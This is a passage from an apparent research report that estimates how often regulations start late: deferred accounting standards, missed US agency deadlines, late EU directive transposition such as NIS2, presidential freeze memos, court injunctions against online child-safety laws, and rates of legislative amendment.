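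IFRS 16, which brought most leases onto company balance sheets, took effect on schedule, three years after the IASB issued it. IFRS 17 was deferred even though it had a longer timetable of more than three and a half years, so a generous timetable doesn't explain why IFRS 16 started on time. A standard can also take effect later in the EU than the IASB requires, because the EU must adopt it into law before European companies have to use it. The EU gave companies until January 2014 to apply IFRS 10, 11 and 12, a year longer than the IASB did.

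Choosing the American standards takes more judgement, because the FASB publishes small corrections and complete overhauls in the same series. The twelve below are among its most far-reaching changes since 2001 on topics that IFRS 1 to 17 also cover. Leaving out lesser standards probably raises the deferral rate, since small changes need little preparation. The dates are for companies that report on a calendar-year basis.

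| US standard (year issued) | Original start | Final start | Who got more time, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business combinations and goodwill (2001) | July 2001 and January 2002 | Unchanged | |
| Impairment and disposal of assets (2001) | January 2002 | Unchanged | |
| Share-based pay (2004) | July 2005 | January 2006 | Larger listed companies, to avoid a change in mid-year |
| Fair value (2006) | January 2008 | January 2009 | All, for most non-financial items, because of problems in applying it |
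| Business combinations, revised (2007) | January 2009 | Unchanged | |
| Consolidation (2009) | January 2010 | Unchanged for most | Companies with interests in certain investment funds, while joint work with the IASB went on |
| Revenue (2014) | January 2017 | January 2018 | All, because the standard came out late and needed new systems |
| Measurement of financial instruments (2016) | January 2018 | Unchanged | |
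| Leases (2016) | January 2019; private companies 2020 | Listed unchanged; private January 2022 | Private companies: too many new standards at once, then the pandemic |
| Credit losses (2016) | January 2020; private companies 2021 | Larger unchanged; others January 2023 | Smaller listed and private companies: too many new standards at once |
| Hedging (2017) | January 2019; private companies 2020 | Listed unchanged; private January 2021 | Private companies: too many new standards at once |
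| Long-term insurance (2018) | January 2021; private companies 2022 | Larger January 2023; others January 2025 | All insurers: new systems, then the pandemic |

At least some companies got more time to adopt eight of the twelve standards (67%). Large listed companies in general got more time for only four (33%): share-based pay, fair value, revenue and insurance. Smaller or private companies got more time for six (50%). Their median delay was also longer, at 24 months compared with 12 for large companies, counting the group with the longest delay under each standard. The 24-month figure includes a second extension of the revenue standard in 2020, which let private companies that had not yet applied it wait another year.

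For large companies, 7 of the 29 start dates on the two lists (24%) were postponed, by a median of 12 months. The boards postponed six, and the SEC postponed the seventh, for share-based pay. A simple 95% interval is about 10% to 44%, but the real uncertainty is greater because the revenue standard, a joint project, counts twice, and someone else might pick a different American list.

The average also hides a wide gap between the most demanding standards and the rest. Eight of the 29 standards required especially large amounts of new data or new calculations: the two boards' standards on revenue, leases and insurance, plus IFRS 9 and the US standard on credit losses. For large companies, five of these eight started late (63%), compared with two of the other 21 (10%). It is easier to identify the demanding standards once the deferrals are known, so the true gap may be smaller. Deferral is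 not certain even for demanding standards, since both lease standards started on time for large companies.

### Later dates for smaller companies

In 2019 the FASB changed how it sets effective dates for new standards. Companies had complained about having to apply so many at once, particularly after the revenue standard, according to Accounting Today's *FASB votes to defer effective dates of major standards*. The new policy, described in FASB's *Background Information and Basis for Conclusions*, divides organisations into two groups. Larger public companies apply a new standard first. Smaller public companies, private companies, charities and employee benefit plans follow, normally at least two years later, according to Thomson Reuters' *The FASB's New Philosophy for Effective Dates*.

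The FASB first applied this policy to standards it had already issued, so the changes counted as deferrals. Deloitte's *FASB tentatively changes effective dates for new accounting standards* lists three more years for smaller listed companies to adopt the credit losses standard, and one more year for private companies to adopt the leases and hedging standards. Accounting Today's *FASB makes deferral official for leases, CECL, hedging and insurance standards* reported that private companies' date for the insurance standard moved from January 2022 to January 2024. The FASB later added another year because of the pandemic.

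The FASB can write a later start date for smaller companies into the original text of newer standards. It did so with a 2020 standard on convertible debt, which took effect in 2022 for larger public companies and in 2024 for everyone else. Both dates held, so a count of deferrals would not include this standard, even though smaller companies had more than three years to prepare.

The rate of deferral can fall because rule makers set more realistic or more generous deadlines, without any rule taking effect sooner. If the FASB had originally planned for smaller listed companies to start applying the credit loss standard in 2023, there would have been no 36-month deferral to count, but the standard would have applied to them on the same day. The time from issue to application is harder to distort. For credit losses, it was about three and a half years for large companies and six and a half for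 smaller listed ones.

A planned gap still has advantages over repeated extensions. Companies know when to spend money, and those that start later can learn from the first group. The SEC made a similar argument in 2005, when large companies told it that many of their first-year costs under section 404 would not recur. According to Deloitte's *Much to Be Thankful For*, the FASB also let a company that counted as small for the credit loss standard in November 2019 keep the later date even if it grew too large to qualify. The disadvantage is that investors in smaller companies wait longer for the information.

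### How far accounting resembles technology law

Accounting standards and technology laws often depend on data or systems that are not ready. An insurer applying IFRS 17 needs data about groups of contracts that its old systems may not hold, and MiFID II needed a database that did not yet exist. Both also burden small firms more, because much of the cost of a new system is fixed.

Section 404 resembles technology law more closely than the boards' standards do. Congress passed it, the SEC wrote the detailed rule, the PCAOB wrote the audit standard, and COSO wrote guidance. The SEC granted each of its first four extensions while waiting for a document from the PCAOB or COSO. A technology law that needs implementing rules and technical standards depends on other bodies in much the same way.

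Political conflict is usually much weaker over accounting rules than over technology regulation, because companies have to publish accounts anyway and most disputes are about method, cost and timing. There are exceptions. In 2004 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill to limit the new rules on counting employee share options as an expense, though the Senate never passed it. In March 2020 Congress let banks postpone the credit loss standard, even though the FASB had kept the original date for large ones. Less conflict should mean fewer deferrals and, especially, fewer attempts to remove a duty altogether.

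On the other hand, accounting dates are easier to move. A board or regulator can change them by its own vote, and the SEC made four of its six section 404 extensions without first inviting public comment. A legislature has to pass an amendment, which takes more agreement even when it acts quickly. These differences have opposite effects on how often rules are delayed, so the 24% rate for large companies is a weak guide to how often technology laws start late. The contrast between rules that need extensive new systems and rules that don't is more likely to apply to technology laws, because it depends on the work firms have to do.

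## Late implementing rules and late national laws

A duty can also start late because the implementing rule, technical standard or national law it depends on isn't finished, even if the timetable in the original act hasn't changed.

Reversing cameras became mandatory in new American cars about three years late because the implementing rule was late. In February 2008, after a series of accidents in which drivers had backed over small children, Congress gave the Department of Transportation three years to write a rule on what drivers must be able to see behind them. Carmakers would then have up to four years to comply. The Act let the department reset its own deadline by writing to Congress, and it did so repeatedly. It issued the rule in March 2014, after parents and safety groups had sued. Congress never changed the four-year limit for carmakers, and all new cars had to comply by May 2018.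 Had the department met its original deadline, they would have had to comply by early 2015 at the latest.

### How often US agencies miss their deadlines

Congress sets a deadline for only about 8% of the rules that federal agencies write. Agencies met 27% of those deadlines between 1988 and 2003, according to the main academic study, Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), which is summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) cites the same study's finding that agencies finished an average of 386 days late, or 508 days for significant rules. These averages can include only finished rules, so the full delay is probably longer.

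A larger count shows better compliance. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found about 4,320 deadlines from 1995 to 2014 in the government's regularly published list of rules in preparation. Of the 2,684 deadlines with good enough records to judge, agencies met 47% and missed just over 1,400. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met almost 65% of its deadlines, while the departments of transportation, agriculture, energy, defense and homeland security each met about 40%.

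Two narrower counts show much higher rates of missed deadlines. The consumer group Public Citizen examined 159 rules with deadlines in 2011 and found that agencies had missed 78% of them. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the EPA had missed 256 of 338 deadlines (76%) under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act.

Some rules are never issued. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, identified 390 laws from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Department of the Interior, which manages public land and wildlife, new power to write rules. They searched for rules that the department had proposed by 1990 under each law. Of the 390 laws, 160 (41%) led to a final rule. The share was 63% where Congress had ordered a rule and 36% where it had allowed but not required one.

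| Sample | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with deadlines, all agencies | 1988 to 2003 | 27% on time |
| Deadlines with usable records, all agencies | 1995 to 2014 | 47% on time |
| Rules with deadlines, all agencies | 2011 | 22% on time |
| EPA deadlines under one law | From 1990 | 24% on time |
| Laws allowing or ordering Interior Department rules | 1947 to 1987 | 41% led to a rule |

### Why the counts differ

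In Atherley's data, agencies met more than 70% of their deadlines in 2000 but less than 35% in 2011, close to Public Citizen's figure for that year. Most of the 2011 deadlines came from two very large laws, the 2010 health care reform and the Dodd-Frank Act on finance. The Clean Air Act amendments had also required hundreds of actions from one agency. Agencies seem to do worst when a single law requires many new rules at once, so 47% is probably too optimistic for a large reform.

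Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between 27% and 47%. Atherley counted many kinds of action as meeting a deadline, gave agencies the benefit of the doubt on vague dates, and left out cases where a note attributed the delay to a lawsuit or showed that Congress had approved it, all of which raises the compliance rate. Gersen and O'Connell's period also includes the years before 1995, when Atherley puts compliance below 21%, although the records for those years are poor. But the two studies share nine years, during much of which Atherley found agencies complying fairly well.

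The 41% from Yackee and Yackee measures whether rules were ever published, not whether they were on time. A rule published ten years late would count as a success, and only 27 of the 390 laws contained a deadline. Most of the laws also allowed a rule without requiring one, so an agency could decide against it without disobeying the law. The more worrying figure is that 37% of mandatory rules never appeared. Slow work explains little of this. Among laws passed by 1980, which had at least ten years to produce a proposal, 67% of those requiring a rule led to one, compared with 63% in the full sample. However, the data are old and cover one department.

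Deadlines seem to speed agencies up by about 100 days on average in Gersen and O'Connell's study, a modest gain when a typical rule takes almost a year and a half. Groseclose (1994), in *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda*, found that the EPA's own forecasts were no more reliable than Congress's deadlines. Between 1989 and 1992, the agency missed 86% of the dates it had published for proposing clean-air rules, by almost five months on average. Rules with a congressional deadline slipped about as often as the others.

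Deadlines are often unrealistic from the start. Agencies need 500 to 600 days on average to finish a rule they have already proposed, but Congress often allows less than two years for the whole rulemaking. In an extreme example from *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023), Congress gave the nuclear regulator three years to decide on a licence for a waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the Department of Energy, the applicant, had about $25 million left for a process it expected to cost $14 million a month.

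Agencies are much better at meeting deadlines set by courts. Atherley found just under 600 such deadlines, and agencies met almost 80% of them. For example, Public Citizen and a trade union asked the workplace safety agency in 1993 to issue a rule on hexavalent chromium, a cancer-causing industrial chemical. They sued unsuccessfully in 1997, then sued again in 2002 and won. The agency then agreed to propose a rule by October 2004 and issue the final version by February 2006, and it met both deadlines.

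Court deadlines would not necessarily fix most of the problem. More than 500 of them applied to the EPA and the Department of the Interior, which are also the two best large agencies at meeting Congress's deadlines. The EPA still met nearly 90% of its court deadlines, compared with 65% of those set by Congress. But a court usually sets its date years into the process, sometimes after the agency has negotiated it, and an agency can give a few court orders priority by neglecting other work. In a 1991 case about late decisions on generic drugs, judges refused to help one manufacturer because an order would only have moved it to the front of the queue and everyone else back a place.

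### Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 is the best-documented case, because the law firm Davis Polk tracked its rules for six years. The Act required about 400 rules from more than a dozen agencies, and about 280 of these had a deadline. By July 2012, regulators had finished only 81 (37%) of the 221 rules whose deadlines had passed.

The backlog then shrank slowly. In July 2016, Davis Polk counted final rules for 274 of 390 requirements (70%). Of the 271 requirements whose deadlines had passed, 200 had a final rule (74%). Wu, citing a congressional committee's website, gives a lower total of 224 rules written by May 2023. The website was probably out of date, since Davis Polk had already counted more in 2016.

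Regulators may never finish a few of the rules. They had until April 2011 to restrict bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks. They proposed versions in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but finalized none of them.

How soon Dodd-Frank affected firms depended on which agency regulated them. One part of the Act required dealers in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments linked to something like an interest rate, to register with a regulator. Congress put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in charge of most swaps and the SEC in charge of those based on a single company's shares or debt. Dealers began registering with the CFTC at the end of 2012, but dealers in the SEC's swaps did not have to register until late 2021, almost nine years later.

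These delays weakened the law for years without anyone having to argue for weakening it. They also gave opponents more time to influence the rules. Agencies weren't necessarily stalling, since many were writing dozens of complicated rules at once. Some legislators also said they cared more about the quality of the rules than about meeting the deadlines.

### European directives and NIS2

EU directives depend on 27 national governments to put them into national law. The Commission's Single Market Scoreboard measures the share of directives that each country has failed to put fully into law. The average was between about 0.5% and 1.6% from 2010 to 2021, and was highest at the end of 2021. In the late 2010s, overdue directives were typically between six months and a year late.

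A rate of about 1% is a poor measure of how often countries are late with new laws, because the Scoreboard divides the missing directives by all of the roughly 1,000 in force, most of them years old. Suppose a country is missing 10 of 1,000 directives, and 40 of the 1,000 came due in the past year. If all 10 are among those 40, the country has a deficit of 1% on the Scoreboard but is late with a quarter of its new directives. The average delay understates how late these directives will eventually be, because it covers directives that are still missing.

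NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, is a better guide to what happens to a demanding new technology law. It requires medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Legislators adopted it in December 2022 and gave member states until 17 October 2024 to pass national laws. Six weeks after that deadline, the Commission opened infringement cases against 23 member states, all except Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania. In May 2025 it sent 19 of the 23 the next formal warning.

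Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 before parliament had passed the bill, and the next government had to start again. The law took effect on 6 December 2025, almost 14 months late, with no general transition period. It covers about 29,500 organisations, compared with about 4,500 under the previous rules. German firms under the law had over a year longer to comply than their Belgian competitors, but they didn't know in advance how long they would have.

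The Commission adopted the detailed security requirements for cloud providers, online marketplaces and similar companies on 17 October 2024, the last permitted day. In January 2026 it proposed amendments to simplify NIS2, although several countries, including France, Ireland and Spain, still had no national law implementing it.

Late transposition was also common for earlier directives. After the May 2018 deadline for the first NIS directive, the Commission opened cases against 17 of the then 28 member states. In 2011 it had done the same to 20 of 27 over a package of telecoms rules. Including NIS2, 60 of 82 national laws (73%) were late or incomplete. Three directives are too few for a reliable base rate, and in some of the 60 cases the country had passed part of what it needed. Still, the figure suggests that a firm facing a new digital directive should expect its country to be late.

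### Cookies and the ePrivacy Directive

The 2009 telecoms package included the rule behind Europe's cookie banners. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to recognise the visitor later. Under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, websites could use cookies if they informed visitors and let them refuse. In November 2009 legislators amended the directive to require consent first, except for cookies that a service strictly needs. Member states had until 25 May 2011 to put the change into national law.

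At most five of the 27 countries met that deadline. Seven had told the Commission by July 2011 that they had written the whole package into national law, but the Irish and Swedish laws took effect only on 1 July. Part of the difficulty was disagreement over what consent meant. The amendment's introductory text suggested that browser settings might count as consent, but many privacy regulators disputed this. In May 2012 the Commission took Belgium, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Slovenia to court over the package.

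Germany took the longest to write the consent rule into its own law. The government maintained that existing law was sufficient, although it gave users only a right to object. In May 2020 Germany's highest civil court interpreted that law as requiring consent, in line with the directive. Parliament passed an explicit rule that took effect in December 2021, more than ten years after the deadline.

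Britain brought its cookie rule into force on 26 May 2011, a day after the deadline for passing it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, announced at the same time that it would give websites up to a year before enforcing the rule, although they were already legally required to comply. As the year ended, the regulator revised its guidance to accept implied consent, for example from a visitor who kept using a site after seeing a clear notice. Judged by start date alone, Britain was practically on time, but during that year its website owners were in much the same position as those in a country with no law.

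In January 2017 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would have needed no transposition. The Commission wanted the new rules to start in May 2018, together with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Parliament settled its position within the year, but member states did not agree on theirs until February 2021, and the two sides never reached a deal. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later that year.

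The ePrivacy Regulation doesn't belong in a count of delays after enactment, because legislators never enacted it. Writers often cite it as a technology law that Europe delayed for eight years, but May 2018 was only the Commission's target, and companies never had duties under the regulation that could start late. Including it would also make the base rate meaningless unless the count included every other failed proposal. The late national cookie laws belong in the count because the 2009 amendment was binding and had a deadline.

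### What happens to the duties

A missing rule or standard doesn't postpone a duty that the act itself spells out. California's amended privacy law, for example, took effect in January 2023 while its regulator was still finishing the rules. But a regulator can exempt firms from such a duty. Some of Dodd-Frank's swaps provisions needed no rule to take effect in July 2011, but they relied on terms that regulators had not yet defined. The CFTC temporarily exempted firms from those provisions and later extended the exemption.

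Other duties have to wait because the act makes them depend on a rule or system that isn't ready. Under Dodd-Frank, swaps provisions that needed a rule could take effect no earlier than 60 days after the final rule appeared. The EU's Medical Device Regulation made registration in Eudamed, a new public database of devices, depend on the database being ready. The regulation began to apply in May 2021, but Eudamed wasn't ready, and companies didn't have to start using its first parts until May 2026.

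Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a government that has failed to transpose a directive generally can't enforce it against a firm, nor can one private party enforce it against another. People can sometimes rely on the directive against the government or claim compensation for the failure. National courts must also interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, as the German court did with cookies. A company in a country that hasn't transposed NIS2 is therefore usually safe from fines under it, but courts may interpret the old national law differently than before.

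To prevent delay, Congress has in rare cases written into a law what happens if an agency issues its rules late. The Congressional Research Service calls these clauses hammer provisions. A 1990 law on food labels stated that the FDA's proposed rules would become final if it had not completed them within 24 months. A 1984 law banned certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste unless the EPA acted in time, so delay no longer helped companies that wanted weaker rules. Hammer provisions seem to work, and the FDA largely met its deadline, but one case study found that it neglected other duties and rushed some of the science.

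Lateness can also be used to justify a formal deferral, as it was with MiFID II's database and the AI Act's missing standards. The REAL ID Act of 2005, which set security standards for American driving licences, went through many such deferrals. The Department of Homeland Security published its final rule in January 2008, less than four months before states were due to comply. Most states could not be ready in time, and the government repeatedly postponed the deadline. Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, notes that the last deadline, 7 May 2025, is 17 years after the first.

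Europe's security rules for wireless devices had a shorter delay. In 2021 the Commission decided that, from August 2024, internet-connected products such as phones, baby monitors and smart watches would have to protect networks and personal data. Manufacturers needed harmonised standards to check most of these products themselves instead of paying an outside body. The standards were running late, so in 2023 the Commission deferred the duties by a year. The standards bodies published the standards in August 2024, the month the duties were originally due to start, and the Commission accepted them with some restrictions in January 2025. The duties started on 1 August 2025.

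## Rules frozen by new governments or suspended by courts

A finished rule with a set start date can still be halted just before it takes effect. New American presidents try to freeze some of their predecessor's rules on their first day in office, and judges can suspend a rule or law when somebody sues.

### Freeze memos

In *Unreasonable Delays*, Heinzerling (2018) traced the presidential freeze to Ronald Reagan and found that every later administration had used it to some extent. The freeze is a memo, usually from the president's chief of staff. It tells agencies to stop sending rules for publication, withdraw rules awaiting publication, and postpone by 60 days (or consider postponing) published rules that have not yet taken effect (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Emergency rules and rules with a deadline from Congress or a court are often exempt.

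A president's memo can freeze only federal agency rules. It can't change a date that Congress wrote into an act or stop a state law. A new European Commission has no equivalent for EU regulations and would have to propose an amendment.

The best evidence on what happens to frozen rules comes from the freeze that George W. Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, ordered by memo in January 2001. A year later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked on every published rule that had been waiting to take effect on the day of the memo. GAO's *Regulatory Review* (2002) found 371 such rules, of which agencies had delayed 90.

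| Position on 20 January 2002 | Rules | Share of the 90 | Share of all 371 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect after one delay of up to 60 days | 67 | 74% | 18% |
| Took effect after a longer delay | 8 | 9% | 2% |
| Had still not taken effect | 15 | 17% | 4% |
| No sign of a delay | 281 | | 76% |

Agencies had also changed the content of 13 of the 90 rules. They had withdrawn one, withdrawn and replaced three, and altered nine. Not all of these changes weakened the rules. The January 2001 rule on anaesthesia dropped the federal requirement for a physician to supervise nurse anaesthetists. Its replacement was stricter because it kept the requirement, though it let states opt out. Several of the alterations were clarifications.

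Some of the 90 delays had causes other than the memo. The Department of Agriculture postponed a rule on reporting livestock prices because it needed to test an electronic system, and the drug regulator gave manufacturers two more years to comply with a rule on aluminium in injected fluids. But GAO could also have missed some delays, because it relied on published notices.

### Which rules to count

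The overall rate of delay was 24% (90 of 371), but many of the 371 were rules that no new government would want to stop. The Department of Transportation published 132 of them and delayed only 15. Many of its rules were routine, such as orders to fix a fault in one type of aircraft or timetables for opening a bridge, and officials soon agreed to let those through. Without that department, the rate is 31% (75 of 239). The memo merely invited independent regulators to take part, and three of them, which published 30 rules in total, delayed none. Excluding those three as well raises the rate to 36% (75 of 209).

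For a disputed technology rule from an ordinary department, 31% or 36% is a better starting point than 24%. Rates still varied widely between agencies, since the Department of the Interior delayed 6 of its 8 rules and the EPA 8 of its 60. The agencies classed 65 of the delayed rules as substantive, but GAO did not report how many of the other 281 rules were substantive, so nobody can calculate a delay rate for substantive rules alone.

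A company that wants to know whether a rule will still be blocked in a year should start from a much lower base rate, 4% (15 of 371). The 24% rate comes from the same freeze, but using it as the chance of a serious delay overstates that chance by a factor of six.

### Whether a short freeze matters

Defenders of freeze memos can argue that a 60-day pause mostly changes nothing. The 2001 figures largely support this, because three-quarters of the delayed rules took effect after a single short delay. The effect on firms was probably smaller still, because GAO tracked effective dates, and compliance dates can fall years later.

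At least two of the 15 blocked rules still applied from their original compliance date, January 2006. The EPA's limit on arsenic in drinking water was still on hold in January 2002, but it took effect the next month, and water suppliers had to meet it on the original schedule. The Department of Energy tried to replace a strict efficiency standard for air conditioners with a weaker one, but a court restored the strict version in 2004, in time for the original date.

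But the pause also gives new officials time to pick out the rules they want to change. *The Frequency of Regulatory Suspensions in the 21st Century* (Febrizio and Liu, 2021) cites the legal scholars Davis Noll and Revesz, who argue that a rule becomes much harder to repeal once it is in effect. Five of the rules delayed in 2001 appeared that December on a White House list of 23 priorities for possible revision. One was the federal rule on the privacy of medical records, which was briefly delayed only because the health department had sent it to Congress late. It took effect in April 2001, and in August 2002 the department removed the requirement for doctors and hospitals to get patients' consent before using their records for treatment or billing. That change came too late to fall within GAO's one-year window.

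So the reply holds for most frozen rules, but not for the few that a new government dislikes. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to what the new officials have said about a rule than to whether it has been frozen.

### Later presidents

Febrizio and Liu used the same method to count postponements in the first 100 days of four presidencies. They compared these counts with the number of "midnight rules", which are published between the election and the inauguration.

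| New president | Rules postponed by 30 April | Midnight rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2001 | 87 | 954 | 9% |
| Obama, 2009 | 27 | 861 | 3% |
| Trump, 2017 | 107 | 841 | 13% |
| Biden, 2021 | 43 | 767 | 6% |

The 9% for 2001 and GAO's 24% are based on almost the same delays. GAO divided by the rules that had yet to take effect, while Febrizio and Liu divided by all rules published since the election, including those already in force. Febrizio and Liu's ratios are useful for comparing presidents, and the two Republicans postponed rules at more than twice the rate of the two Democrats. Withdrawals of unpublished rules were also more common under the administration that took office in 2017 (14 of 157 final rules) than under the one that took office in 2021 (3 of 86), according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022). Neither count includes what eventually happened to the rules.

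*The Trump Administration's Rulemaking Delays* (Steinzor and Desiderio, 2017) gives a well-known list of 42 delayed rules and 13 under review, though at least two rules appear twice. It includes only delays running past 14 July 2017, so it omits rules that were frozen but released by then. It also doesn't count the rules that started on time. The list therefore shows that there were many long delays, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a rule was to have one.

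It does contain some technology rules. One required electric and hybrid cars to make a warning sound at low speed. The road safety agency postponed the rule's effective date four times between February and June 2017 but left carmakers' compliance date at September 2018. In 2018, it delayed that date by a year. Another rule required government technology to be accessible to disabled people. Its effective date was pushed back to March 2017, and the compliance dates for several of its standards were pushed back to January 2018.

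Heinzerling, a law professor and a strong critic of the 2017 delays, argued that many were unlawful. Courts have long treated the effective date as part of a rule, because otherwise an agency could repeal a rule by postponing it forever. To change the date, an agency needs authority from Congress, a sound explanation, and normally public comment, none of which a White House memo provides. Agencies can skip public comment if they have good cause, and in 1981 an appeals court upheld a six-month delay of a mine safety rule.

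In 2017, several agencies relied on section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency postpone a rule's effective date while a court reviews the rule. Heinzerling objected that they were using it to move compliance dates after the rules had taken effect, that they weighed the costs to industry but not the benefits to the public, and that they were delaying rules more for their own review than for the court's. A federal judge in California twice rejected the Department of the Interior's use of section 705, but in one case left the unlawful delay in place. The EPA relied on a different law to pause its methane rule for 90 days, and an appeals court struck down that pause in July 2017.

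Lawsuits are a weaker check on short freezes. As Heinzerling noted, a brief delay often ends before anyone can bring a case.

### Technology rules in the 2025 freeze

Donald Trump's second administration issued its own freeze memo on 20 January 2025. Vaeth's *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* (2025), the official guidance, told agencies to "consider postponing" published rules for 60 days. Nobody seems to have repeated GAO's study for this freeze. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* found nine delay notices in a single week, and CDX's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Freeze* (2025) describes a rule on the solvent trichloroethylene that was postponed to 21 March and then to 20 June, but neither source gives a rate of delay.

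*Taking Stock Of The Trump Administration's Regulatory Freeze* (2025), by the law firm Wiley Rein, provides a small sample of technology rules that the freeze might affect, chosen before anyone knew the outcome. A ban on Chinese and Russian communications technology in connected cars took effect on schedule in March 2025. Restrictions on sending Americans' personal data in bulk to China and some other countries also took effect on time, in April, although the Department of Justice promised leniency until July for firms that were trying to comply. The Federal Trade Commission had adopted new rules on children's online privacy in January, but they were still unpublished at the inauguration. The commission published them three months later, which also delayed firms' deadline because it ran from publication.

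The AI Diffusion Rule fared worst. It limited exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained system). The Department of Commerce published it on 15 January 2025, and firms had to comply from 15 May. Two days before that date, the department announced in a press release that it planned to repeal the rule and would not enforce it.

The repeal then stalled. In February 2026 the department sent the White House a rule for review that was meant to rescind parts of the AI rule, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that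 the AI rule was still legally in force and that the government had five years to bring penalties. Because the department chose not to enforce the rule but left its start date unchanged, a count of moved dates would record the AI Diffusion Rule as having started on time.

### Suspension by a court

A court can suspend a law before deciding whether it is valid. In the United States, courts usually do this with a preliminary injunction, which forbids officials to enforce the law while the case continues. The challenger has to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that a later victory can't repair, and that an injunction is fair and in the public interest. A stay is a similar order that pauses an agency's rule or another court's decision. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2025, federal injunctions generally protect only the parties that sued, so the same law can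 bind one company and not its competitor.

Lawsuits had already blocked some of the rules in GAO's study. In May 2001, a judge in Idaho suspended a rule against building roads in undeveloped national forests, two days before the freeze on it was due to end. At least two more of the 15 blocked rules were on hold because of lawsuits.

State laws to protect children online have met the most resistance among recent technology laws. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that such laws violate freedom of speech. Under California's 2022 design code, for example, online services that children were likely to use had to assess risks to children and set strong privacy defaults. The code was due to take effect in July 2024, but a federal judge blocked it in September 2023. An appeals court lifted most of the injunction in August 2024, but the judge blocked the whole law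 again in March 2025.

Mississippi's law, which requires social media companies to check users' ages and obtain parents' consent, was interrupted for less time. A judge blocked it for NetChoice's members on its start date, 1 July 2024. After an appeal and a second injunction, the appeals court issued a stay in July 2025 that let the state enforce the law. The Supreme Court left the stay in place, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. So far, the litigation has delayed the law for NetChoice's members by about a year.

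NetChoice challenged six state laws of this kind before they were due to start, between September 2023 and October 2024, in Arkansas, California, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas and Utah. Judges blocked all six at least in part. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share blocked is 54% to 100%, and it applies only to laws that an experienced litigant chose to challenge. The figure may also be out of date, because in June 2025 a judge refused to block Tennessee's law, which had started on time that January, and the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. Colorado's AI law has also faced a lawsuit, and a California court delayed some of California's privacy rules in 2023.

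*2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) has a broader count for federal agencies that isn't specific to technology. Its early figures suggest that the government now wins about 50% of disputes over what a statute allows, down from about 70% before the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations. That makes new federal rules more vulnerable, but losing a case doesn't always delay a rule, since a judge may let it operate until the final decision.

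European courts can also suspend EU measures. In September 2023 the EU's General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of its advertisements while it considered the company's case. The Court of Justice reversed that decision six months later. In February 2024 the General Court refused a similar request from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to suspend its duties under the Digital Markets Act.

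## How often a law's content is changed, and the case of California's privacy law

Freezes and court orders mostly affect when a rule starts. Legislators can also change what a law requires at any time after passing it. Political scientists have tracked thousands of laws from enactment and used survival analysis to study when legislators changed them. Most of these studies count any change, whether it weakened or strengthened the law.

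### How soon legislators amend new laws

*Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021), the broadest count, tracked amendments month by month to 2,660 laws that parliaments in France, Hungary, Italy and Britain passed between 2006 and 2012. By the end of 2012, legislators had amended 591 of them (22%).

The 22% understates how often laws are amended in the long run, because many of the laws were still young in 2012. A fairer measure is the 591 first amendments divided by the 90,780 months the laws were observed, which gives a rate of about 0.65% a month, or 7.5% a year. If that rate were constant, legislators would amend about 21% of laws within three years and 32% within five. The actual rate was highest in the first 20 to 30 months and then fell steeply. British laws were more than twice as likely as the others to be amended in any given month.

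Longer laws were more likely to change. Each extra 1,000 words raised the hazard of change by about 0.8%, so a law 50,000 words longer than another would have a roughly 49% higher hazard. The average law in the sample had about 9,300 words. A long law contains more provisions that somebody may want to change.

Laws that went through an impact assessment before adoption were 32% to 42% less likely to be amended in a given month. The assessments seemed to matter most after a change of government. When a party from the other side of politics took over, laws without an assessment became about 30% more likely to be amended in a given month, while those with one did not. But governments choose which laws to assess, and they may choose the ones they have prepared most carefully anyway. Brenner and Fazekas also counted brief and thorough assessments the same. They present the result as an association,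 not as proof that assessments make amendments less likely.

The hazard can fall over time even if no law becomes safer, so a law that has survived its first 30 months is not necessarily fairly safe. Suppose half of all laws have a 20% chance of a first amendment each year and the other half have a 2% chance. Legislators would amend 11% of the laws in the first year. After ten years, they would have amended most of the laws in the first group, and the hazard among all the laws not yet amended would be about 4%.

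The figures on repeated amendments fit this explanation. When Brenner and Fazekas counted every amendment instead of only the first, they found 1,763, or about three for each amended law. The rate of amendment stayed roughly flat as laws aged, so some laws seem to keep being amended for as long as they exist.

### Major laws and their repeal

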